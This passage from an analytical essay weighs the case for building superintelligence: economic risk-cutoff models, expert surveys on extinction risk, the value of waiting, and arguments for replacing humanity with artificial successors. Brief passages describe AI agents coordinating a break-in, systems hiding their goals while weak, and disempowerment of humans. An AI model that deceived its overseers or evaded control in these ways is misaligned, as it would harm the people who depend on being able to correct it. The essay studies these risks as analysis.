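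Another reader asked what Bostrom's simple model would imply about killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The model treats this as equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the trade monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, and noted that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. His reply is fair, but it means the cutoff cannot serve as a rule for deciding what to do.

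Several readers also objected that people might live longer without superintelligence. Medicine might slow ageing, and some people hope to preserve their brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom accepts that either would make it reasonable to wait longer. His paper considers a treatment that cuts the rate of ageing by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than they would in 10 years at present death rates. But he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, even though the risk of building superintelligence seems much less worth taking if people might live longer without it.

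### Surviving without power

Jones and Bostrom both begin with two possible outcomes of AI, one in which everyone dies and one in which people become richer or live longer. Neither model includes an outcome in which people survive but can no longer shape their future, although gradual disempowerment could easily end this way.

Bostrom's later models don't add this outcome either. They vary the launch date, the death rate, the quality of life and what developers know about the risk, but if a launch fails, they count only the years people lived before it. In his conclusion, Bostrom recognises that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human goals, might leave many people alive. He infers that people could tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment, plausibly up to 100 per cent under his assumptions. This follows if only survival matters, but it leaves open what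 kind of life the survivors would have.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives economic reasons to expect survivors. If several superintelligences compete, humans can flee from one that takes too much. If there is only one, it may prefer taxing people for a long time to robbing them once, as a secure dictator might. If it has no interest in the long term, people can still withhold their future work unless it deals with them fairly. Humanity escapes complete ruin in all three cases, but is worse off in each than in the one before. The argument depends on humans producing something worth taking or buying, and cheap machines could reduce the value of human work to almost nothing.

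A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the missing outcome can matter. In it, the future without superintelligence is worth 1, success 1.3, powerless survival 0.2 and extinction 0. The figure of 1.3 is within the range of Jones's model, where success with 10 per cent growth and a risk aversion of 2 is worth 1.05 times the status quo, or 1.41 times if mortality also halves.

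If the only possible outcomes are success and extinction, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.3, or 23 per cent. Now suppose that there is also a 30 per cent chance of powerless survival. Even with no risk of extinction at all, building is worth

0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.97,

which is less than 1, so people should not build. More generally, let *s* be the value of success, *w* the value of powerless survival and *y* its probability. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then

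1 − 1/*s* − *y* × (1 − *w*/*s*).

The table shows how this cutoff changes under three sets of values. The value of success in the last column comes from Bostrom's simple model, in which people live 35 times as long.

| Chance of powerless survival | Success 1.3, powerless survival 0.2 | Success 1.3, powerless survival 0.9 | Success 35, powerless survival 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23% | 97% |
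| 10% | 15% | 20% | 87% |
| 20% | 6% | 17% | 77% |
| 30% | Do not build | 14% | 67% |

The possibility that humanity survives but loses control is decisive only if success would be a modest improvement on life today and losing control would be very bad. People who think a comfortable life under successors would be almost as good as life today can largely ignore it. Even if they thought losing control would be very bad, they would accept a very large risk if they expected success to be worth 35 times as much as life today.

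Bostrom's unit, the quality-adjusted year, could make even powerless survival an argument for building. If successors kept people alive for 1,400 years at a fifth of their present quality of life, that would count as 280 quality-adjusted years, seven times the 40 people have now. But many people would refuse to live that way for 1,400 years, much as a prisoner might not see a very long sentence as a benefit just because it included good medical care. Some of Bostrom's online critics also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If powerless survival were worth −1 in the illustrative example, a 14 per cent chance of it would be enough to rule out building.

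The models may also count powerless survival as success. People who live for centuries in comfort because their successors allow it would score as highly as people who control their own future. But if there were a 1 per cent chance each year that the successors withdrew their protection and everyone died, life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to 93, and Bostrom's cutoff would fall from 97 to 57 per cent. At 2.5 per cent a year, people would live no longer than they do now, so the prospect of longer life would not justify any risk.

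To include the missing outcome, in which humans survive without power, the formula needs one more term and two more numbers. The first number is the probability of that outcome, which is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of extinction. The second is how bad such a life would be. Jones could base his value of life on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but there is no market from which to estimate what people would pay to keep humanity in control of its future.

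## What can be known before the choice is made

The probabilities in calculations like Jones's and Bostrom's come mostly from asking people what they expect, because no one has launched a superintelligence before. When economists estimate how dangerous a job is, they can count the workers who have died doing it.

### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's newest survey, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent), and analysed 1,580 of them. It asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from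 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Estimates this far apart can lead to opposite decisions. Under Jones's cutoff of 4.9 per cent, for example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent should favour building superintelligence, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should oppose it. The survey figures don't fit this cutoff exactly, because they cover loss of power as well as extinction.

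The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

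*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The philosophers Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran one of the oldest surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

| Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
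| 170 conference participants and AI researchers | 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, assuming that machines come to do most jobs as well as a typical person | No date | Mean 18% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
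| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | A catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |

The figures in the table measure different outcomes, so they don't show one quantity changing. AI Impacts counts a future in which everybody lives comfortably but nobody has any power as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute does not. The institute's definition does include a plague that kills a fifth of humanity, which AI Impacts leaves out. The Delphi study's threshold of $100 billion is lower than the cost of some hurricanes.

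The results also depend on who answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe an average of 24 per cent, while the most cited AI researchers gave it 8 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose average was 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. AI Impacts tries to avoid attracting mainly worried people by hiding the topic in its invitations and paying people to respond, according to its *FAQ*. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. If others like him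 declined, the results are too high. They could also be too low, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less.

Asking AI systems has not solved these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was also 10 per cent, and their answers varied much less than those of humans. But models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include reports of the human surveys, so their agreement is poor evidence that the number is right.

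### Why discussion does not settle it

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts would converge after hearing one another's reasons. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for about eight weeks. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

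Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose both groups learn of an incident that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its odds of a catastrophe by three. The worried group's estimate rises from 20 to 43 per cent, and the sceptics' rises from 0.12 to 0.36 per cent. Both groups have responded correctly, but the gap between them in percentage points has more than doubled. To bring the sceptics up to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't, and arguments about known facts rarely provide evidence that strong.

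The two groups initially disagreed so much because they had different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics tended to expect slow change and to point out that threats to a whole species are rare. The worried participants reasoned from what a more capable agent could do to a less capable one. The groups disagreed much less about the long run. The worried group put the chance of AI doing humanity severe harm in the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

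Forecasters also disagree about how people will respond. In the institute's 2026 survey, some experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Estimates that assume such a response are dangerous to use as advice. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that forecasters may give a low number because they expect governments to restrict AI, so a government that cited the number as a reason to do nothing would make it wrong. Some forecasters state their assumption about regulation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

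Nobody can check forecasts of extinction by superintelligence against experience, as people eventually can with most forecasts. When a good weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days, and anyone can check this after a few hundred of them. But no superintelligence has been launched so far, and if a launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Comparisons with other events don't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on which events are chosen. New technologies have very rarely killed most of their users, while the arrival of a more powerful society has often been disastrous for the people already living in a place.

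Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but those records may be weak evidence for the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100. AI researchers' forecasts of their own field have been unstable. Portfolio reports that in 2022 these researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. The date was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

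Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises, some refused to give a number for the same reason, while three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered between 60 and 80 per cent. Such estimates are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't measure the danger, so they can't support a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 2 per cent or 10.

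### If progress becomes much faster

People may know more later, if AI doesn't advance faster than they can study it. In September, more than twenty researchers considered the possibility that it will. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who together laid the foundations of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

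The acceleration would come from the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues modelled, in which better AI helps to produce still better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that once systems reach expert level, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether this would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The research that Chan and colleagues cite gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, a system that spent three months in safety review would fall behind by as much progress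 as now takes two and a half years.

Other constraints might well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. If experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve, the limited data suggest that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion driven by software alone. The largest training runs take three months or more. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028, though models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but they think newer systems are probably approaching the productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculate would start an explosion.

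Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at AI companies. The company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

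Some of this ignorance is avoidable. To estimate *r* better, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and the companies already have these figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them, and perhaps placing independent auditors inside the companies. Disclosure would help people predict how soon superintelligence might arrive. They would learn much less from it about what a superintelligence would want, which the companies don't know either.

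### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, independently, Claude Henry worked out how a decision should change when it is irreversible and more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher were considering environmental choices, such as whether to develop a wild valley. If people leave the valley alone this year, they can still develop it next year, but once they develop it, they cannot undo the change. Even someone who doesn't mind risk should therefore require more than a positive expected gain before developing it. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

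The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose that building it now brings a gain of 100 with a probability of 70 per cent and a loss of 150 with a probability of 30 per cent, while not building it is worth 0. The expected value of building now is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

Waiting has a cost, because people go without the benefits for longer. Say that it reduces the gain from 100 to 90. During the wait, researchers develop a test that catches half of the dangerous systems, which people then don't build. Waiting is worth

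0.7 × 90 − 0.15 × 150 = 40.5.

If researchers learn nothing by waiting, the odds and the possible loss stay the same but the possible gain is smaller. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 = 18, which is less than building at once.

The test doesn't have to be very good, but it must not reject too many safe systems. In this example, waiting beats building now if the test catches about 16 per cent of dangerous systems. A test that caught half of the dangerous systems but also rejected a quarter of the safe ones would reduce the value of waiting to just under 25. Even if that test rejected no safe systems, a system that passed would still have an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous.

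Information matters more when the possible loss is larger. If the loss is 300 instead of 150, building now is worth −20, and waiting without learning anything and then building is worth −27, so without the test people should refuse to build. Waiting for the test that catches half of the dangerous systems is worth 18, so building superintelligence is worth considering only with that test.

The case for waiting assumes that people can learn about the danger without being exposed to it. Biologists can study the valley's wildlife before anyone builds there, but the best evidence about how a superintelligence behaves would come from the superintelligence itself, when it might be too late to use it. Theory may help a little, but waiting is useful mainly if researchers can learn about the danger from systems that are still weak enough to stop.

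### Whether weaker systems can teach enough

Researchers have already learned from such systems. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could coordinate a break-in, which people could previously dismiss as speculation. Investigators could then read the agents' messages, and developers could change how they isolate and monitor their systems. Each new generation of models may also be better at assisting research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

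The main reason for doubt is that a system hiding its goals would behave well while it was weak, so the first real test would come only when it was strong enough to win. Better monitoring might reveal the pretence earlier, but Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI to oversee AI.

Engineers can test a small model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel because they know how to convert the results to full size. AI developers have similar rules for some purposes, and can predict from small training runs how well a larger model will perform. Nobody has found such a rule for predicting a larger model's goals. Without one, even perfect results in tests of weaker systems might tell us very little about the goals of a stronger one.

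In the example above, if a test caught half of the dangerous systems among weak models but only a tenth among strong ones, waiting would be worth 22.5, slightly less than building now. Knowledge of how models work internally may carry over better than test results. If researchers could identify how deception arises inside a model, they might find the same mechanism in a stronger one that passed every behavioural test. This depends on stronger models working in similar ways, which is plausible if developers improve them in small steps but much less so after a sudden change of method.

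### Models of pacing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan studies how much depends on what is known before a choice is made. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make its models stronger and research to make them safer. A regulator promises that the monthly risk of irreversibly losing human control will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance will come more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the company. The regulator must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

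Gan's illustrative scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and making this advance at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or 17.2 months in total, which is within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

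One plan comes close to this limit. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the company can use most of the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over and lose 13 per cent of what the services would have been worth to them over five years.

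The plan relies on safety lessons from weak models still working on strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as the models improve, the plan fails even when safety research is as productive as assumed. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if all the knowledge carries over, but only to about 30 per cent if half of it is lost. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, pausing later is slightly better, and the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27 per cent chance.

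A pause can come too late to help. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given strength in use, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause prevents further steps, but the existing model remains dangerous during it. In the scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when models are improving fastest. Pausing in the final weeks without increasing safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. The numbers come from judgements that nobody has been able to test, and the analysis assumes that the company obeys. The main result doesn't depend on the 75 per cent figure or on very precise numbers, because extra time helps only as much as people learn about safety during it.

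Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use a similar distinction in a model of economic growth. They point out that halting growth is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Growth can then lower the total risk by bringing safety methods sooner and making people rich enough to pay for them. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general. It applies to superintelligence only if continuing to live with present dangers, such as nuclear weapons, is riskier than developing superintelligence.

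Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that many industries might adopt but that could turn out to cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so it should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when it is improving faster. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the harm. The model suits AI in hospitals or banks, where other industries could learn from a disaster in one. It suits superintelligence less well, because years without a disaster would also make people more confident in a system that was hiding its aims.

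### Avoiding the worst outcome

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, people could still use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction or something worse, so the rule seems to favour refusing to build it. This reasoning is a strong form of the precautionary principle.

Maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. Nobody following it would cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst outcome is being killed by a lorry. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that it makes sense only when the probabilities are very uncertain, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy in 2006, added that the outcomes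 must be realistic possibilities, so that people don't have to guard against everything they can imagine.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and the surveys make it hard to dismiss as unrealistic. The probabilities are very uncertain, although people who accept the survey answers as a rough range would say they are not completely unknown. The condition about gains is the most doubtful. Healthy people in a rich country might reasonably feel they already have enough, but someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has a great deal to gain, and the safe option guarantees them very little.

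Maximin also works only if one option is safe. If humanity gave up superintelligence, it could still die out in a nuclear war or a pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented. Extinction is then the worst outcome of either option, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts see large dangers apart from AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15 per cent from all causes, compared with 10 per cent from AI. But most people would survive a catastrophe of that size and could still build superintelligence later.

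Defenders of precaution can answer that building superintelligence adds outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent suffering under successors that nobody can remove. Maximin would then favor not building it, but only if such outcomes are realistic enough to count. Otherwise, people have to compare how likely extinction is under each option, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

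The comparison is easier for a delay than for a permanent refusal. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that building it now carries a 10 per cent chance. Waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. If safety research in those years cut the risk from building it from 10 to 8 per cent, the overall chance of survival would rise from 90 to 91 per cent. Over a thousand years of refusal, the same yearly risk would add up to a 63 per cent chance of extinction, unless people found other ways to make the world safer.

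## Whose values the weighing should use

Comparisons of this kind count the end of humanity as a total loss. Some people object that artificial successors might have good lives of their own, which would offset part of that loss or all of it. In the earlier example, with the future without superintelligence worth 1, success worth 1.3 and extinction worth 0, the highest acceptable risk of extinction was 23 per cent. If *s* is the value of success and the successors' lives are worth *e*, this cutoff becomes

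(*s* − 1) / (*s* − *e*).

With *s* still at 1.3, an *e* of 0.5 raises the cutoff to 38 per cent. If *e* is 1 or more, people should launch at any level of risk, because the successors' lives would make up for everything humanity lost.

Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with suitable artificial minds would be good, or that people should accept it. Successionists therefore give *e* a high value. No measurement can show they are wrong, because they and their opponents disagree about what matters.

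### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), made one of the most careful cases for this view. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out the flaws that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
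3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to such minds instead of humans.
5. People should therefore let humanity die out and leave its resources to the artificial minds.

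The third step, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral premise. He derives it from a more familiar duty not to enrich ourselves in ways that do far greater harm to future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in the 1980s that this duty is hard to explain. A policy that ruins the climate also changes where people live and whom they meet, so different children are born. Someone living in that climate in 2200 cannot say that the policy made her worse off, since without it she would never have existed. Most people still think the policy was wrong. Shiller concludes that the duty must concern how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good reason why such a duty should forbid lowering their well-being but never require raising it. He adds that if only harms counted, the duty would rule out nearly every policy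 with distant effects, because nearly all of them do some harm.

Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he rejects force and suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children rather than natural ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether anyone is obliged to take part, and he allows people to keep having natural children.

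Shiller also considers whether people could improve themselves instead. Medicine might cure ageing, and genetic changes might make people kinder. He expects building good minds from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, which he thinks artificial minds could use far more efficiently. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life on earth, since wild animals suffer a great deal. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier. Shiller allows this reading, as long as they say which assumption they reject.

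### Children, destiny and worth

Moravec relied more on kinship than on welfare. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He regarded this as an inheritance, and The Futurist reports that he expected the machines to share our goals and values. He also thought that a person is a pattern of mental activity that could continue in a computer, so in his view people who moved into machines would not have died. Someone who doubts that people would survive uploading can still accept Shiller's argument, which requires only that the new minds live well.

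Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasons that no government or organisation controls the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to welcome it as a great transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves to things that someone designs. In the abstract of a talk he gave in February (Sutton 2026, *The future of AI*), he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

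Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Few people think death is good because it is inevitable. The question would only change from whether to create successors to which ones to create. Sutton also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something else. But building a successor settles the future for those other people too. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will happen whatever anyone decides.

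Sutton also compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who misbehaved. Parents don't need one, because a child grows up among millions of people of similar strength, with courts and police to restrain the few who become dangerous. Patel argued that kinship alone is not reassuring, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a new generation of them. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio said that Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

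Unlike Sutton, Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, requires that a successor be worthy. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, part of his interview series on the "worthy successor", he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A powerful system with no inner life would presumably not qualify. On this view, what people build matters a great deal, and a careless launch could waste the whole opportunity.

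The idea has a following of uncertain size. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported in May on an invitation-only symposium about worthy successors. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time among AI researchers in Silicon Valley. Qureshi writes in the introduction to an interview with her that a few of them hope machines will run the world. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile account, calls the view fairly widespread in Silicon Valley.

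### Conscious successors

Shiller's argument would fail if the successors felt nothing, because they would then have no well-being. He assumes that they would be conscious and sketches his reasons in a footnote. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If neurons control behaviour and machines can do what neurons do, then machines could one day act exactly as people do. It would then be hard to deny that they had experiences, just as it is hard to deny this of animals that behave much like us.

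Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether today's language models are conscious. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so they would describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any. Philosophers also disagree about what consciousness requires. Some think any system performing the right computations would be conscious, and others think consciousness requires living tissue or a particular physical structure. Shiller calls doubt about whether computation is enough very reasonable. But he warns that resting the whole case against replacement on this doubt is precarious, because a better theory of consciousness could remove it.

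Suppose successors have a 60 per cent chance of being conscious and would live twice as well as humans if they were. Their expected well-being is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the human level, which seems to favour replacement. But successors built in the same way would probably all be conscious or all not, so replacement would carry a 40 per cent chance of a future with nobody to enjoy it. Since the replacement Shiller describes would take generations, people could create some of these minds, live beside them and study whether they are conscious before giving up anything permanently.

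His second assumption, that it will be comparatively easy to build minds without human vices, is at least as doubtful. Nobody yet knows how to give a powerful AI system a chosen set of goals, and companies competing for customers have little reason to select AI systems for their capacity to live well.

### Adding up well-being

Shiller leaves open whether the aim should be to create as many good lives as possible or to make whoever exists as well off as possible. Suppose the energy that supports one human, whose life is worth 50 units of well-being, could run ten successors with lives worth 60 each. If we compare total well-being, the successors have 600 units to the human's 50, and the case for handing over resources is overwhelming. The comparison of averages is only 60 to 50, and the number of successors makes no difference to it.

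Judging outcomes by total well-being or by average well-being leads to conclusions that most people reject. If only the total counts, a trillion lives with 1 unit of well-being each are better than ten billion with 50 each, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only the average counts, a universe with a single blissful mind is better than one with a planet full of people who are almost as happy. Designing artificial minds for maximum well-being would mean trying to build what the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974 called a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more enjoyment out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

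The problem arises among humans too. Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, argues that an impartial spectator who wanted to maximise human welfare could decide to enslave or eliminate "low grade" individuals. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to distrust the same reasoning when machines are the high-grade individuals. Refusing to add up benefits at all would go too far, since a health service adds them up when it treats a thousand patients rather than ten. But the health service is choosing between ways of helping people who already exist or soon will, and adding may be a good guide to that choice without being a good reason to change who exists.

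### Whether replacement wrongs anyone

If artificial successors replaced humanity, the humans who were never born could not complain. If replacement wrongs anyone, it wrongs the living, who might lose their hope of grandchildren and of someone to carry on their work. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could instead make present lives more meaningful, partly by providing what philosophers call a collective afterlife, the human-like lives that go on after our own. This helps only if the successors care about some of the same things as the living, since a composer, for example, would gain little from successors who never listened to music.

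Shiller's principle applies only if living people would lose comparatively little. If many of them would give up a great deal to keep humanity going, replacement would be a large loss to them, and the principle does not imply that they should accept it. Shiller treats their attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But grief is bad for the person who feels it even when it rests on a mistake, and people can want their own people to continue without believing that others are worth less.

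The goal would also be hard to reach through voluntary replacement. Suppose that 5 per cent of 8 billion people kept having enough children to replace themselves and taught those children to do the same. Humanity would settle at 400 million instead of dying out, and those people would still need farmland. Shiller would accept small human communities, but only a token number. To get from 400 million to that, somebody would have to pressure families that wanted children, and replacement would then plainly wrong them.

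### Two futures

Comparing two futures with the same total welfare makes it easier to see the role of welfare in this dispute. In one, human descendants live on Earth for thousands of years. In the other, the same number of artificial successors live equally good lives in their place. The 8 billion people alive today live equally well in both.

On an impersonal view, an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, whoever has it. The person-affecting view counts only the effects on people already alive. This example assumes that each life is worth 50 units and that there will be a trillion later lives. The table gives totals in billions of units and varies one or two details at a time.

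| The future with successors | Total with human descendants | Total with successors | Impersonal view prefers | Person-affecting view prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every respect | 50,400 | 50,400 | Neither | Neither |
| Successors live 10% better | 50,400 | 55,400 | Successors | Neither |
| Successors live 10% better, people now alive 10% worse | 50,400 | 55,360 | Successors | Human descendants |
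| Successors live 10% worse, people now alive 20% better | 50,400 | 45,480 | Human descendants | Successors |

The person-affecting view can endanger humanity where the impersonal view protects it, as the last row shows. Bostrom's calculation favours a gamble with extinction because it too counts only the living. On both views, the outcomes in the first row are equally good. Anyone who strongly prefers the human future in that row must be relying on something other than the amount of welfare.

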